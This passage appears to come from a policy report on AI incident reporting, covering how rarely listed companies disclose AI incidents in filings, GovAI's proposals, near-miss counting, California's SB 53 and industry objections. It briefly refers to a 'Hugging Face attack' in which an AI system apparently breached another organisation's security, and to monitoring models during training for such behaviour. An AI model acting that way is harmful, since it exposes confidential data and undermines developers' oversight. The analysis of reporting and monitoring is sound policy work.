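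Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger sample and a looser test. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and found 1,901 that involved a company with filings both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk. For half of the incidents, the company didn't disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). The other study found a similar share, 1.3%, but both use the AI Incident Database, so they aren't independent evidence.

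Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because nobody in particular can sue over a harm spread across the public, so it rarely has consequences for the company.

The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is better evidence that companies have learned to mention AI risks than that they report more of their failures, because once a company has added a general warning that its AI may produce false information, every later incident of that type counts as disclosed. When a company had already disclosed the risk before an incident, it left the passage unchanged or made only unspecific edits afterwards in 88% of cases.

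The biggest problem with using this sample to check benchmark gains is that it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had shares on a US exchange. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. Even for listed companies, a warning about a type of risk doesn't show how often a particular model fails. One bad chatbot answer is also very unlikely to matter to an investor in a company of Alphabet's size.

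### Proposals to widen reporting

The Hugging Face attack led to several proposals for broader reporting rules. GovAI, a research organisation, made seven recommendations in its September brief:

- Make developers report near misses as well as harm.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
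- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons with the industry.

Reporting near misses would do the most to make counts useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists evaluating safety measures as a use of such data. Suppose a failure causes harm in one case out of 20, and a model causes five harmful incidents a year. Collecting the 49 incidents needed to detect a halving of the incident rate would take almost ten years. Including near misses would raise the count to about 100 events a year, so six months would be enough. This calculation assumes that people notice near misses as reliably as harm, which is doubtful because a near miss has no victim to complain.

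Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited time, so it had to measure the trend in disempowering conversations from those that users had rated. Keeping graded failure counts for each model version would also help, and developers could do this without keeping the conversations themselves.

But GovAI doesn't ask for exposure data in any of its seven recommendations. It wants to learn why systems fail, and a thorough investigation of one case is more useful for that than a rate. Wider rules would also cause a jump in reports in their first year, because covering near misses and offering safe harbours both lead to more failures being reported. Comparing reports from before and after the change would make newer models look worse than they are.

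In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require monitoring during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, which would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But outsiders wouldn't learn the results unless the law also required developers to report them.

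#### Objections

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53, arguing that it would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harm. This objection has some force against assessing catastrophes that have never happened, but it is a poor argument against publishing failure rates, which measure what models have already done.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad definitions of a reportable incident would bury serious reports under trivial ones, that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, and that near misses should be reported voluntarily. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to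 competitors.

The Forum is right that an official who must respond to every report doesn't want thousands of minor ones. But estimating a failure rate requires a large number of minor events. A law could meet both needs by requiring a prompt report of each serious incident and a quarterly total of near misses, with exposure figures. A total needs no root-cause analysis, so the objection to short deadlines hardly applies to it.

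The Forum's voluntary alternative to mandatory reporting gives outsiders no data. Under a March 2025 agreement, member companies share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records because of OpenAI's public announcement, although both companies belonged to the Forum.

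Other critics think the laws cover too little. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on training cost or computing power can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They also say that no standards exist for AI incidents, so reports from different companies may not be comparable, and that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

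Developers of open-weight models can't observe most failures, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the companies that deploy a model as well as the one that trained it. Only deployers could supply exposure figures for these models, and each would see just a small part of the total.
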